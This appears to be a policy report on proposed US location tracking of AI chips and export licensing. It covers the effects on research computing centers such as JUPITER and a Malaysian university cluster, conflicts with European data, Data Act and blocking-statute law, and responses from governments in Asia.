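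The fear that tracking could lead to remote control still has some basis. In its 2024 paper, IAPS wrote that regulators might one day lock or slow down chips in forbidden places, if designers added further mechanisms. The private 5G design described earlier includes such a lock. Neither feature is part of an ordinary ping, so a government could accept pings and refuse both features, provided the rules kept them separate.

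Using existing security features also does little to protect the records. A hacker who broke into a central register could learn where thousands of AI servers were and who owned them without touching a chip. A separate register in each host country, with only the details the checks require, would limit the damage from any one break-in but make it harder for BIS to notice a smuggling network that operated across several countries.

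## What would tracking mean for a university or research institute?

A research institute in Germany or Japan does not currently have to tell US regulators where its AI servers are, but one in Singapore or Malaysia may have to accept reporting conditions before it can buy new ones. In March 2026, Fudan University's AI governance center argued that if location verification became a precondition of a license exception, US regulators could trace the servers of "even research institutions in Europe or Asia" and see the operational status of their chips.

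Fudan University wrote about a draft rule that the US government had withdrawn 11 days earlier. Fudan's argument depends on several assumptions, some closer to current law than others.

### Would an institute need a license exception?

A license exception matters only to a buyer that would otherwise need a license. Institutes in Germany, France, Japan and South Korea generally do not need one, but new servers in Singapore and Malaysia generally do. BIS can attach a reporting duty to a license as easily as to an exception, so Fudan University's argument is much stronger in those two countries.

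The argument also assumes that BIS would make location checks a condition. BIS already requires information in return for some exceptions, such as Notified Advanced Computing, which covers certain less powerful chips. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) explains that before using this exception for a sale to China, an exporter must tell BIS the chip's model, the quantity, the value, the end user and the expected use. BIS then has 25 days to decide whether to require a license. But this information describes the sale and would not show where the chip was a year later.

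Fudan University expected the location checks to come from the Chip Security Act. However, under the June 2026 text from the U.S. House of Representatives, even an institute in Germany that needs no license or exception could face checks. The checks might also be milder than Fudan University expected, because it based its argument on the 2025 bills, which required location verification, while the June text would also accept an on-site inventory.

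A ping would show whether a chip was switched on and connected, as Fudan University assumes. A regulator would learn little from this about a research cluster, because some computing centers switch off idle servers to save electricity. Hundreds of chips could stop responding on a Friday evening and respond again on Monday, though none had moved.

Fudan University also assumes that the servers have an approved location, and that moving them elsewhere could end an institute's exception and trigger General Prohibition Ten. A German institute that bought its servers without a license has no approved location for them.

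Fudan University's argument is a fair account of what the United States could do with a worldwide licensing rule or a tracking law, but it does not describe the duties that institutes in Europe, Japan or South Korea have today.

Fudan University expected buyers using an exception to show that they had been in business before October 2022, a test meant to expose shell companies. A genuine AI institute founded in 2024 would fail it unless BIS counted the history of the university or ministry behind the institute.

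### JUPITER and a cluster of 40 chips

JUPITER, at the Jülich research center in western Germany, is Europe's first exascale supercomputer, meaning it can perform a billion billion calculations per second. It has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200s, each combining an ordinary processor with a GPU of the same generation as the H100. At about 15,800 TPP per chip, the whole machine has roughly 380 million TPP. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers together with European governments, owns JUPITER, and the Jülich research center operates it.

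A public university in Malaysia with 40 H100s in five servers would have about 630,000 TPP, or one six-hundredth of JUPITER's. A university in Singapore would be in the same legal position.

Under current law, EuroHPC and Jülich do not have to send BIS regular reports about JUPITER. They would need to check the US rules before selling it, sending parts of it abroad or giving Chinese institutions a large share of its computing power. The Malaysian university can keep using the servers it has. If it wants a sixth, the seller must get a license unless an existing license or exception covers the sale, and BIS could require the university to report where the server is. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule has a conditional 30-day clause for shipments already on their way, so a server in transit on November 19 might reach the university without a license.

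The wait for a BIS decision could be a bigger problem for the university than the reports. The university often has to spend a research grant by a fixed date, and it cannot make BIS decide by then. It may also be unable to follow the application closely, because the seller usually files it.

The June text of the Chip Security Act would not require either machine to have a chip security mechanism just because it was already running. New chips, including spare parts, would need one. At the American supercomputing center's replacement rate of 0.45 percent, JUPITER would need about 108 new chips a year, so it would gradually come to contain both chips with a mechanism and chips without one.

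Jülich might hear from the US government sooner than that, because the June text would let the Commerce Department check the location of chips already abroad. As a well-known public institution, Jülich could ask Commerce to accept its signed statements that all its chips were accounted for. The Malaysian university could ask for the same, but Commerce might be stricter there because it considers the diversion risk in Malaysia higher than normal.

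If a check failed, the final rule could require a report to BIS after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. A failed check would not by itself prove a violation, but ignoring a duty to report it would be a violation.

The draft worldwide licensing rule that the government withdrew in March would probably have applied to new purchases, such as a future machine of JUPITER's size. At 380 million TPP, that machine would equal about 6,300 of Nvidia's GB300s, well above the reported level of 1,000 at which a buyer would have needed US approval before applying for a license. Fudan University expected that such a buyer would have to disclose the data center's purpose, everyone who rented its computing power, and the architecture of the AI models. A public computing center would have much more trouble answering those questions than a company that trains one model, because the center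 serves many research groups that change from year to year, and some of them choose a model's architecture only after months of experiments on the machine.

The small cluster's 40 H100s equal about 11 GB300s, so under the withdrawn draft an order of that size would have received the simplified treatment reported for small purchases. BIS mentions no such treatment in its summary of the November rule. The draft might therefore have been easier for this one university than the rule BIS adopted, unless the simplified treatment came with the tracking that Fudan University predicted.

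| Machine | Situation | Who must act | What they report | If a check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | Current law | EuroHPC or Jülich, before a transfer or change of use that needs a license | Nothing regularly | No regular check exists |
| JUPITER | Chip Security Act, June text | Probably suppliers for new chips; possibly Jülich for inspections and information | Possibly locations, users and failed checks | Time to verify or repair, then possibly a report to BIS |
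| A new machine of the same size | Worldwide licensing like the draft | The buyer seeks US approval, then the supplier or buyer seeks a license | Possibly the machine's purpose, users and AI models | BIS could suspend the license if someone broke a condition |
| Malaysian university cluster | Current law | The seller, for new servers; the university, if a condition is directed at it | Whatever the license requires | Breaking a license condition violates the EAR |
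| Malaysian university cluster | Chip Security Act, June text | Probably the seller for new chips; possibly the university for inspections and information | As for JUPITER, but possibly more often | As for JUPITER, with the license also at risk if its conditions are broken |
| Malaysian university cluster | Worldwide licensing like the draft | The seller and the university, with simplified treatment | Customer details, and possibly location and status | Possible loss of the simplified treatment |

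### Keeping track of equipment on campus

Universities usually keep a register of expensive equipment for their accountants and funders, which may list a server as one item, with the name of the professor whose grant paid for it. A chip inventory would need the serial number of each AI chip, its building and its current user, and someone would have to update it whenever a technician moved a part. A computing center can read most serial numbers over its own network, but a department with two servers in a storeroom may have to check them in person.

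The June text covers only data center chips, so a laboratory workstation with ordinary gaming cards would probably not need a mechanism, even if a student used it to train AI models. The university would still have to work out which of its machines contain data center chips.

In many research clusters, users connect to a few login servers, while the machines with the AI chips sit on an internal network. A landmark server could not ping those chips until an administrator let its messages through. The extra step would delay the reply slightly, but this would hardly matter in a country as far from China as Germany.

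If a cluster has no outside connection, for example because it processes patients' records, an on-site audit could replace the pings. The hospital or university would need to decide who could enter the room and what the auditor could see, but checking serial numbers does not require access to patients' data.

### Loans, repairs and old servers

Researchers share equipment more freely than companies do. If the Malaysian university lends a server to another Malaysian university for a year, the server has a new user, so the loan is an in-country transfer and generally needs a license. Sending the server to a partner in Singapore is a reexport and generally needs one too. A German institute would not normally need a license today to lend a server to another institute in Germany or France. Under the June text, either loan could require adding a chip security mechanism to an old server.

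Letting the partner log in is usually simpler than sending it a server, since the November rule restricts remote access only for certain customers. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes BIS's long-standing position that foreigners could use a program on an American server without this counting as an export, provided they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. A Malaysian university could therefore give colleagues in Japan an account on its cluster without applying to BIS, although it might need a license to ship them one of the servers.

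Repairs can involve two shipments with different rules. BIS explains that its definitions of export and reexport do not include shipments into the United States, so a university can send a broken chip back to an American factory without a US export license. Sending it to a repair center in a third country is a reexport. The replacement is a separate shipment and may need a license if it is going to Malaysia. A university there would benefit from asking the seller to include several years of spare parts in the first license application.

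Disposal deserves more attention than it usually gets. Universities often sell old equipment to dealers or at auction, and a dealer may not know or care who the next buyer will be. A five-year-old H100 could still be valuable to a smuggler. If tracking became mandatory, the sale could also require a tracking mechanism that older servers were built without. Destroying the chips and keeping a certificate with their serial numbers would be safe, but it would deprive poorer laboratories of useful machines.

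The amount of paperwork would depend partly on the size of the cluster. If Jülich replaced 108 chips a year and spent half an hour explaining each replacement, the work would take 54 hours a year. At the same failure rate, the cluster in Malaysia would lose only one chip every five or six years. But somebody at the university would still have to learn the rules, answer BIS's letters and notice when a professor planned to lend a server to a friend abroad. A large computing center can assign this work to its lawyers, but at a small university it would probably go to the administrator who runs the cluster.

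### When a supplier stops answering

For a research institute, losing technical support could be worse than a fine. General Prohibition Ten covers servicing as well as use, so a repair firm that had heard a plausible rumor of a violation might stop work before anyone had established the facts. If the rumor were true and the firm kept working, it might lose its access to American technology, which would hurt it more than losing one customer.

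If a supplier withdrew its support, the effect would depend on what it had been providing. A cluster can often run for months without new software, but a cooling failure or a broken network switch can stop it the same day. Students might then miss deadlines because of a shipment made before they arrived. An institute can reduce this risk by keeping its purchase records. It can also ask for a support contract that requires the supplier to explain its suspicions and allow time for an answer, although the contract cannot make the supplier break US law.

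BIS has already protected some users from a similar interruption. In its May 2026 guidance on Chinese-headquartered buyers, BIS let "bona fide" data center operators keep using and servicing their chips, but it did not say whether a university's computing center counts as one. A center that runs an ordinary service for researchers probably should count, but the protection lasts only until BIS gives further notice.

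### Is a Chinese university a "company"?

In its summary of the November rule, BIS describes the customers it means to restrict as "companies" headquartered in China or another D:5 country. Its explanation of the data center requirement instead uses the phrase "an entity" headquartered there. A Chinese university is an entity, though not a company in the ordinary sense. BIS has also put Chinese universities, including Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, on its Entity List.

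The broader reading is safer. The rule is meant to keep computing power from contributing to China's military and intelligence work, and some Chinese universities do military research. It would make little sense to restrict a toy manufacturer in Shenzhen but not those universities. A lawyer could still argue that BIS should have used one word throughout, particularly if BIS tried to punish an institute that had relied on the narrower wording.

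An American university with a laboratory in Singapore would want to count as a company so that it could use the license exemption for "companies" with US headquarters. If BIS applied the restriction to Chinese universities, it could hardly deny American ones the exemption on the ground that they are not companies.

The rules are clearer when a Chinese university buys the servers itself. Xiamen University, for example, has a branch campus near Kuala Lumpur. The May guidance applies to "entities" headquartered in China wherever they are located, so a new AI server for that campus would need a license because of both its parent university and its location. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirms that the guidance covers complete computers containing the restricted chips.

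### Visiting researchers

A person has no headquarters, so whether the November rule covers a researcher's use of a cluster may depend on who the work is for, rather than on the researcher's nationality. If a Chinese citizen works for a university in Munich and uses its cluster for that university's research, the computing power goes to the German university. But Tsinghua University in Beijing might be paying the same person to spend six months in Munich finishing a Tsinghua project. The rule might cover that work, because it applies to computing power provided "to or for" an entity in a D:5 country, directly or indirectly.

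An institute could record which organization each project belongs to. Going by each user's passport instead would wrongly count a Chinese professor with a permanent post in Munich and miss a German professor running calculations for a laboratory in Shanghai.

US law also treats giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national as a "deemed export" to that person's country, even if nothing crosses a border. According to a National Law Review summary of BIS's 2022 answers, the main new controls on advanced chips did not apply to deemed exports, but older antiterrorism controls covering Iran, North Korea and Syria did. Under those answers, a Chinese postdoctoral researcher in Munich could receive chip technology that an Iranian colleague would need a license to receive.

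According to BIS's *FAQs for Advanced Computing Rule* (2022), a foreigner who had lawfully received technology before the new controls took effect needed no further license for it, but did need authorization to receive different technology, even in the same category. BIS has changed the chip controls several times since 2022, so an institute should check the current rules before relying on these answers.

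Most users of a supercomputer would never encounter this problem. They get an account and the published manuals, but no information on how to design a GPU. The risk is greater for a team that works with a chip company on unreleased hardware.

### Could a research machine exceed the threshold?

The Malaysian cluster could not supply 12 million TPP to Chinese institutions even if it gave them all its chips, because it has only about 5 percent of that. Its next purchase might change this, since a single rack of Nvidia's Rubin chips has roughly 12 million TPP.

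On JUPITER, about 760 chips, or 3 percent of the machine, are enough to exceed the threshold. Whether a joint project with a Chinese university does so may depend on how BIS measures computing power that many users share. A supercomputer's users usually wait in a queue and then run a calculation on many chips for a few hours, whereas a cloud customer may rent the same chips for months.

A climate project that used 1,000 of JUPITER's chips for ten hours would have nearly 16 million TPP at its disposal while it ran, which is above the threshold. But it would use only 10,000 chip-hours, and if BIS averaged those over a year, they would amount to little more than one chip. To be safe, a computing center could cap the total number of chips that users from D:5 institutions can occupy at once. That would slow their work without necessarily reducing the total computing they could do.

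The threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which may include networks of research computers. Several European supercomputers with a common login would probably not count as linked if each center still ran its own queue, but they might if a system automatically moved jobs and data between them.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems does not cover climate research, so a climate institute that wanted to give a Chinese partner more than the threshold would have to apply for a license. When a commenter asked in 2023 about international work on health and the environment, BIS answered that its licensing policies could allow "certain types of collaboration when warranted", if the parties sufficiently reduced the risk of diversion. That answer concerned earlier rules, so it offers some encouragement to an institute with a good case but does not guarantee a license.

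Institutes can use their comments on the November rule, due by January 19, 2027, to ask BIS to settle these questions. The most useful request would be a definition that distinguishes a few hours on a shared machine from a long rental. The June text of the Chip Security Act would give them another opportunity, since it would require Commerce to consult technical experts from academic institutions and other research organizations. But the clause does not limit the consultation to Americans or prevent a computing center from explaining what the checks would mean for its own machines.

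## Does tracking conflict with European data and sovereignty law?

EU law has no general ban on telling a foreign government where a server is, so a simple location check would probably be lawful in most cases. But reports that name employees, identify customers or reveal business secrets could break several European laws, particularly if a cloud company sends them directly to the US government.

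### Data on a server and data about a server

European disputes over American technology have mostly been about the data that people process on servers, such as emails, patient records and company designs. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can order an American cloud company to hand over such data even if the company stores it in Europe. A ping reveals only the chip's rough location and whether it is switched on, not the data it processes. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, supporters of the May 2025 version of the Chip Security Act argue that the checks would not collect user data or change the chip's performance.

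The CLOUD Act and chip tracking can affect different companies. If a French bank keeps its records with Amazon in Paris, the CLOUD Act is a risk whether or not the chips there respond to location pings. If the bank runs its own AI servers, a US court has no American cloud company to order to hand over the records, but a tracking law could still require the chips to prove where they are.

Information about a server can be sensitive too, since regular pings could reveal that a defense ministry had expanded its computing power. A government might also resent a US law that makes it prove its servers are in Bonn, even if it does not mind Washington knowing that they are there.

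CSIS compares tracked chips to the F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have backed away from or reconsidered buying the jet, partly because they worried about US control through its software. The comparison is imperfect, because the F-35's rising cost also mattered and a chip's signed reply to a ping gives nobody control of the chip. But owners of either product depend on American companies for updates and spare parts, so a dispute over one obligation can quickly spread to those supplies.

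### When is a server's location personal data?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects information about identifiable people, not companies. A ping showing that a German company's chip is within 400 kilometers of Frankfurt normally reveals nothing about any person.

The same information can become personal when a record links it to a name, as some university equipment registers do. If a self-employed researcher keeps an AI server at home, the server's address is also the researcher's address.

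DOT Europe's *EU Data Act Joint Industry Concerns* (2023), a paper from an association of internet companies, cites an EU court decision that the same dataset may be personal or non-personal depending on context. In September 2025, the EU's highest court similarly held that coded data can be personal for an organization that knows whom the codes refer to, but not necessarily for a recipient that has no reasonable way to find out. A list of chip keys could be personal data for a university that knows who uses each machine, but anonymous for a landmark operator that sees only the keys.

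Other ways of checking chips cause more difficulty than pings because they collect personal data. A live video tour records the employees in the room, an inspector's report may name the technician who opened the rack, and usage logs can show that a particular researcher was working at 3 a.m.

A company needs a legal ground to share its employees' personal data with the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The GDPR allows a company to process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but the obligation must come from EU law or the law of a member state, so a US law is not enough. The company could argue that it has a legitimate interest in keeping its supply of chips, but it would have to weigh that interest against its employees' privacy. It would also need a lawful way to send the data to the United States. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework of 2023 permits transfers to American companies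 that have joined it, but BIS cannot join.

The simplest solution is to omit people's names. BIS needs to know which chips are present, and it can learn that without knowing who photographed them. The GDPR is therefore a minor problem for pings and a manageable one for inventories and inspections. It would be a serious obstacle to plans like the old supercomputer safeguards, under which US officials could examine logs of users' activity.

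### Would Article 32 of the Data Act stop a request from BIS?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), known as the Data Act, also covers non-personal data. Article 32 requires cloud companies to prevent foreign governments from obtaining such data held in the EU if the disclosure would conflict with EU or national law. Prighter's *International governmental access and transfer* reproduces the article, which sets out how a company should respond to a foreign order.

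Suppose BIS orders a cloud company in Frankfurt to say which of its customers use which AI chips, and how many.

1. The company checks whether an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, covers the order. If one does, the order can be enforceable in Germany.
2. If there is no agreement, the company asks whether obeying could conflict with EU or German law, for example by revealing a customer's trade secrets. If it could not, Article 32 does not stop the company from answering.
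3. If there is a risk of conflict, the company may answer only if the US legal system offers certain safeguards. The order must be specific, and US law must require BIS to give reasons and show that the demand is proportionate. A US court must also be able to review the company's objection and take account of the interests that European law protects.

Even when the company is allowed to answer a request, it must disclose as little as the request permits. It must also tell the customer beforehand, unless secrecy is necessary for law enforcement.

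A duty to report every chip would probably fail the third step. Article 32's example of a specific order is one linked to "certain suspected persons or infringements", whereas general tracking would cover companies that nobody suspects. The June version of the Chip Security Act would also exempt most of the Commerce Department's decisions from ordinary court review. An order about 500 chips that a known smuggler had handled would have a better chance of passing, provided the company could challenge it in court.

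It is less clear whether Article 32 covers a cloud company's own equipment list. The regulation refers to "any non-personal data" that these companies hold in the EU, which seems broad enough to include one. However, the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions Data Act* (2026) says Article 32 is meant to protect customers' data. The document disclaims any official status, but its narrower reading fits the rest of the article, which is about warning customers.

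| How the information reaches its recipient | Does Article 32 apply? |
|---|---|
| A cloud company tells BIS how many chips each customer rents | Probably, if this conflicts with EU or national law |
| A cloud company sends BIS a list of its own hardware | Unclear |
| A carmaker tells BIS about servers it runs only for itself | No, because the carmaker is not a cloud provider |
| A cloud company sends readings to Nvidia | No, because this is a transfer between companies |
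| BIS obtains readings that Nvidia stores in the United States | Probably not, because the data is no longer in the EU |
| A landmark outside the EU times a chip's reply | Probably not, because the landmark produces the measurement itself |

Nvidia's role leaves a large gap in the protection. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms in *International governmental access to data* that the rules do not restrict exchanges between companies or cover data held outside the EU. A cloud company in Frankfurt could therefore have to refuse a request from BIS while lawfully sending much of the same information to Nvidia's monitoring service, and BIS might then obtain it from there.

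Cloud companies also have to recognize legal conflicts. DOT Europe complained that this would require them to compare the constitutional law of two countries, which few small companies can do. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur helps them get an opinion from the responsible authority. If no answer arrives within a month, the company may refuse the foreign request. When a request may affect national security or defense, the company must ask for an opinion and follow it. A cloud company that ran servers for the German armed forces therefore could not decide by itself to give BIS details of those servers.

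### What may Nvidia do with its customers' readings?

The Data Act's rules on "connected products" could matter more to Nvidia than Article 32. A connected product collects data about its own use or surroundings and can transmit it. The European Commission says servers are outside these rules unless the user owns, rents or leases them. An AI server that a carmaker in Stuttgart owns and uses for its own research is therefore probably a connected product. The status of a cloud company's servers is less clear, because the definition excludes products that mainly process data for someone other than the user.

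If the rules apply, Nvidia may use the server's non-personal readings only under a contract with the user. It may not use them to learn about the user's assets or finances in a way that could weaken the user's market position. It may pass them to third parties only to fulfill that contract. These limits also bind manufacturers outside the EU.

BIS would be a third party, so if Nvidia's contract with a customer did not mention disclosure to BIS, Nvidia could face a US order to provide the readings and a European ban on doing so. Nvidia could avoid this by writing the disclosure into its contracts, and a company that depended on its chips would have little choice but to sign. The provider of a monitoring service must at least tell a customer beforehand whether it intends to let third parties use the data. This is a real legal conflict, but it affects Nvidia more than BIS, and careful drafting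 could remove much of it.

### Security rules for data centers

The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires most large cloud and data center companies to manage cybersecurity risks, including risks from their suppliers. They must send a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. The directive does not prohibit answering a landmark's pings, but an operator would have to assess the risk of opening its firewall to them. If an attacker got in that way, the operator would have to explain the breach to its national regulator, even though a US rule had required the opening.

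The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Its main duties start on December 11, 2027. If the US defense bill became law at the end of 2026 with its June schedule unchanged, the first tracking requirements would begin by December 31, 2027, 20 days later. Nvidia would then need tracking software that satisfied both laws. This should be possible, because the bill's June text does not direct Commerce to require anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity.

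National security remains the responsibility of each EU country, so France or Poland could forbid its military data centers from answering foreign pings, even if general EU rules allowed it. The US government would then have to accept other evidence that the chips were still there, or grant an exemption. This is probably the most serious conflict for the servers it affects, but they are likely to be a small share of Europe's AI servers.

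### The blocking statute

The EU's best-known defense against foreign laws is *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (1996), usually called the blocking statute. It forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, and European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on those laws. A company that suffers losses because of these laws can sue whoever caused the losses.

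The European Commission's *What is the blocking statute?* confirms that the statute's annex lists only US measures on Cuba and Iran, not the Export Control Reform Act or the EAR. One entry covers US sanctions rules against reexporting American goods to Iran, which could matter if a German company wanted to sell its old servers there. Nothing in the annex prevents the company from reporting that the servers are still in Frankfurt.

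The European Commission also states that the EU does not recognize the extraterritorial application of foreign laws and considers it contrary to international law. This objection could apply to a US tracking requirement, but it does not by itself prohibit companies from complying. For that, the Commission would first have to add the US law to the annex. The addition would normally take effect after two months unless the European Parliament or the member governments objected.

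Data center owners would then have to break either EU law or US law. But the statute allows the Commission to let a company comply with US law if refusing would seriously damage the company or the EU. A cloud company that might lose its supply of AI chips would have a strong case for an authorization, and so would most of its competitors. The Commission could grant so many exceptions that the ban had little practical effect.

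The EU's highest court considered a similar dilemma in 2021, after Telekom Deutschland had canceled its contracts with Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under US sanctions. Telekom's parent group made about half its sales in the United States. The court held that the EU's ban on complying with the sanctions applied even without a specific order from a US authority. But it told the German court to consider whether reinstating the contracts would cost Telekom too much.

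The Commission has lately been cautious about using the statute. On October 9, 2026, the United States added the International Criminal Court in The Hague to its sanctions list, and European governments condemned the decision. In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) urged the Commission to activate the statute promptly. On December 4, Justice Commissioner Michael McGrath still gave no clear answer when journalists asked about it, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*. If the Commission hesitates to use the statute for a court on EU soil, it is unlikely to use it soon against checks meant to keep chips out of China.

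### Britain and Switzerland

British data protection law still resembles the GDPR, but the EU Data Act does not protect a British cloud company's customers in Britain. The UK has its own blocking law, the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980. European Sanctions' *United States* describes it as a defense of trade with Cuba, Iran and Libya, but ministers can also use it to forbid people in the UK to give a foreign authority commercial information if the demand infringes British sovereignty. The government used the act against Reagan's pipeline ban in 1982, which is a direct precedent for using it against a US reexport control.

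Britain has had less reason than some EU countries to quarrel over chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* lists it in the rule's top tier, which had nearly unrestricted access to them. Switzerland was in the second tier, which CSIS links to its tradition of neutrality.

Swiss law could make inspections particularly difficult. Switzerland's ban on performing official acts for a foreign state can also apply to private individuals, so an auditor who counted chips in Zurich for BIS might need the Swiss government's permission. Passing a Swiss business secret to a foreign authority is also a crime, so an owner who reported only its own chips would face less legal risk than one who also reported which customers used them. A ping would probably raise fewer legal problems in Switzerland than a visit because it does not require anyone to enter the country, although data centers elsewhere might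 prefer a visit.

### The objection of January 2025 and the $40 billion pledge

The European Commission objected to the AI Diffusion Rule on the day the United States announced it. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* argued that the EU should be able to buy advanced chips without limits, and called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Virkkunen was responsible for technology policy and Šefčovič for trade.

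The rule would have restricted 17 of the 27 EU member states, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). Members of the Parliament complained that dividing the EU into tiers threatened its single market. A cloud company with identical data centers in Germany and Poland would have faced different US rules in each country. Their complaint was about unequal access to chips and predated the Chip Security Act.

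Seven months later, the EU said in the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025) that it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. It also planned to adopt "technology security requirements in line with those of the United States" to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". In return, the United States would "endeavour to facilitate such exports once such requirements are in place". The two sides also agreed to cooperate on export controls.

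Šefčovič said the purchases would give Europe a "steady supply" of advanced chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US-EU Trade Framework Includes Export Control, Chip Purchase Commitments* (2025). The same article says the statement suggests that the United States would not export the chips until Europe improved its safeguards. That reading seems too strong, since ordinary buyers in the EU can still import AI chips without a license. The South China Morning Post concluded that Washington had dropped its limits on which EU countries could buy chips but still expected to control where the chips ended up.

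The purchase is also far from certain. *What the US-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, calls the pledge aspirational and notes that it specifies no buyers, quantities or dates. Megaspeed paid an average of about $34,000 per chip for its imports. At that price, $40 billion would buy nearly 1.2 million chips, almost 50 times as many as JUPITER has. The newest chips cost more, so the actual number would be lower.

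CEPA identifies two groups of publicly supported sites that could buy some of the 1.2 million chips. AI Factories give startups, researchers and public bodies access to supercomputers, and EuroHPC had selected 19 by October 2025. AI Gigafactories would be much larger, with about 100,000 chips each. The Commission's April 2025 plan foresaw up to five, which together would hold less than half of the chips. EuroHPC's own budget for buying supercomputers, up to $929 million through 2027, is about 2 percent of the pledge. Private companies would therefore have to make most of the purchases.

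The Commission's plan also announced a Cloud and AI Development Act, intended to help at least triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. To build this capacity quickly, Europe must for now buy American chips, but it also wants to depend less on American technology. A gigafactory could have a European owner and keep all its users' data in Europe, yet contain 100,000 chips that regularly respond to a landmark server under US control.

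Whether such a site would count as sovereign depends on how sovereignty is defined. DOT Europe refers to a leaked draft of an EU cloud security certificate that contained "immunity requirements" against foreign law. The gigafactory could meet these requirements if immunity means only that no foreign government can obtain users' data, but not if it means freedom from any foreign legal duty.

EUbusiness' *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (2026) reports that EU governments adopted two regulations in June 2026 to carry out the tariff commitments in the joint statement. The chip pledge was not among those commitments. By autumn, the disagreements over technology had become more visible. Euronews published *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) on November 12, and on November 30 its *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy*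 (2026) reported that the EU had told Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe.

These objections are not an official European position on chip location tracking. The January 2025 statement came before the bill, and the joint statement does not define "technology security requirements". The phrase could mean stricter customs checks or regular pings.

### Would tracking protect Europe's access to chips?

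American supporters of tracking reply that it would make sales to allies easier to defend. Without it, even close allies can face limits, as Poland and the Baltic states did when the AI Diffusion Rule left them out of its top tier. CSIS suggests that Washington wanted partners that were not only loyal but also able to enforce export controls as strictly as it does. If Poland could have shown that its chips were still in the country, the United States would have had a weaker argument for limiting its purchases.

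This argument is reasonable in Poland's case, because a future licensing rule could restrict the country again. It is less persuasive for Germany, which was in the top tier without any tracking. Neither country would get a guarantee in return, since the joint statement promises only an effort to facilitate exports.

CSIS doubts that compulsory tracking would strengthen the American position. It warns that customers might turn to chipmakers in France, Germany, the Netherlands or Israel because they seemed more neutral, even if their products were no better. It recommends voluntary checks, rewarded with easier access to chips. Voluntary checks would also conflict less with European law, because a company could decline if it could not lawfully provide the information. But smugglers would decline too, so BIS would still need other ways to find them.

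The EU could instead require location checks under its own law, run by a European agency. Companies would then have a European legal duty to provide the information, which would solve most of the GDPR problem. An agreement with the United States could specify when the agency would tell BIS about missing chips, which would address the conflict with Article 32. The joint statement gives both sides a reason to negotiate such an agreement.

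## How have governments in Asia responded?

Malaysia already has the kind of national control that the EU could adopt. Since July 2025, companies have needed a Malaysian permit to send US-origin AI chips out of the country. The United States now requires licenses for exports to five countries, including Malaysia, despite its permit rule, and Singapore, despite its cooperation with US inspectors. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and India are not among those five, so the US rule has put much less pressure on them.

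| Government | US license for an ordinary buyer of AI chips | What the government has done |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Required | Requires export permits, tells data centers to comply with US rules, and reportedly plans one AI system with US technology and one with Chinese |
| Singapore | Required | Prosecutes false declarations and offers to facilitate US checks |
| Indonesia | Required | Urges data centers to check customers and their workloads, and seeks talks with the US |
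| Thailand | Required | Accepts more reporting and wants to know more about its own data centers |
| Japan | Not required | Controls exports of chipmaking equipment and cooperates with the US on protecting technology |
| South Korea | Not required | Controls exports of strategic goods and cooperates with the US on protecting technology |
| Taiwan | Not required | Requires permits to ship strategic goods to Huawei and other listed companies |
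| India | Not required | Has agreed to cooperate with the US on export controls and buy more chips |

### What happens to a country that "tolerates evasion"?

In the November rule, BIS threatens consequences for countries that "tolerate evasion", but its summary does not define the phrase. A government that knew about a smuggling ring and ignored it would clearly be tolerating evasion. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a government that never collected the records that might have exposed the ring.

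The possible penalties would affect countries differently. Import restrictions could hurt Malaysian electronics factories that have nothing to do with AI servers. A new license requirement would make little difference to Malaysia, which already has one, but it would let BIS attach reporting conditions to ordinary purchases in Japan. BIS could also lower a country's status in the export control system, and that country's companies might then lose license exceptions for other goods. BIS mentions the Entity List and temporary export bans as penalties for the people and companies involved in evasion.

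Being on one of BIS's lists of more trusted destinations gives a country limited protection from license requirements. Singapore and Taiwan are both on the list called Country Group A:6, but BIS added only Singapore to the license requirement.

The threat gives foreign governments a reason to carry out the checks that US officials need permission to make on their territory. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, made the same point in milder terms on December 1, saying that only trusted partners would keep their access to American technology. He said he looked forward to working with Singapore and Indonesia on secure exports, according to Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026).

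### Malaysia's export permit

Malaysia's trade ministry announced on July 14, 2025, that exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance US-origin AI chips require a permit under the Strategic Trade Act. The act also requires anyone who knows or has reason to suspect that unlisted goods will be misused to notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping them.

By "US-origin", the ministry presumably meant chips under US export control. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan and the EAR treat them as foreign-made, so a literal reading would leave out most of the chips that smugglers want.

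The permit also covers fewer movements than the US rule.

| What happens to the server | Malaysian permit | US license under the November rule |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian company imports it | Not required | Required |
| The company moves it to its own building elsewhere in Malaysia, for the same use | Not required | Not required |
| The company sells it to another Malaysian company | Not required | Required |
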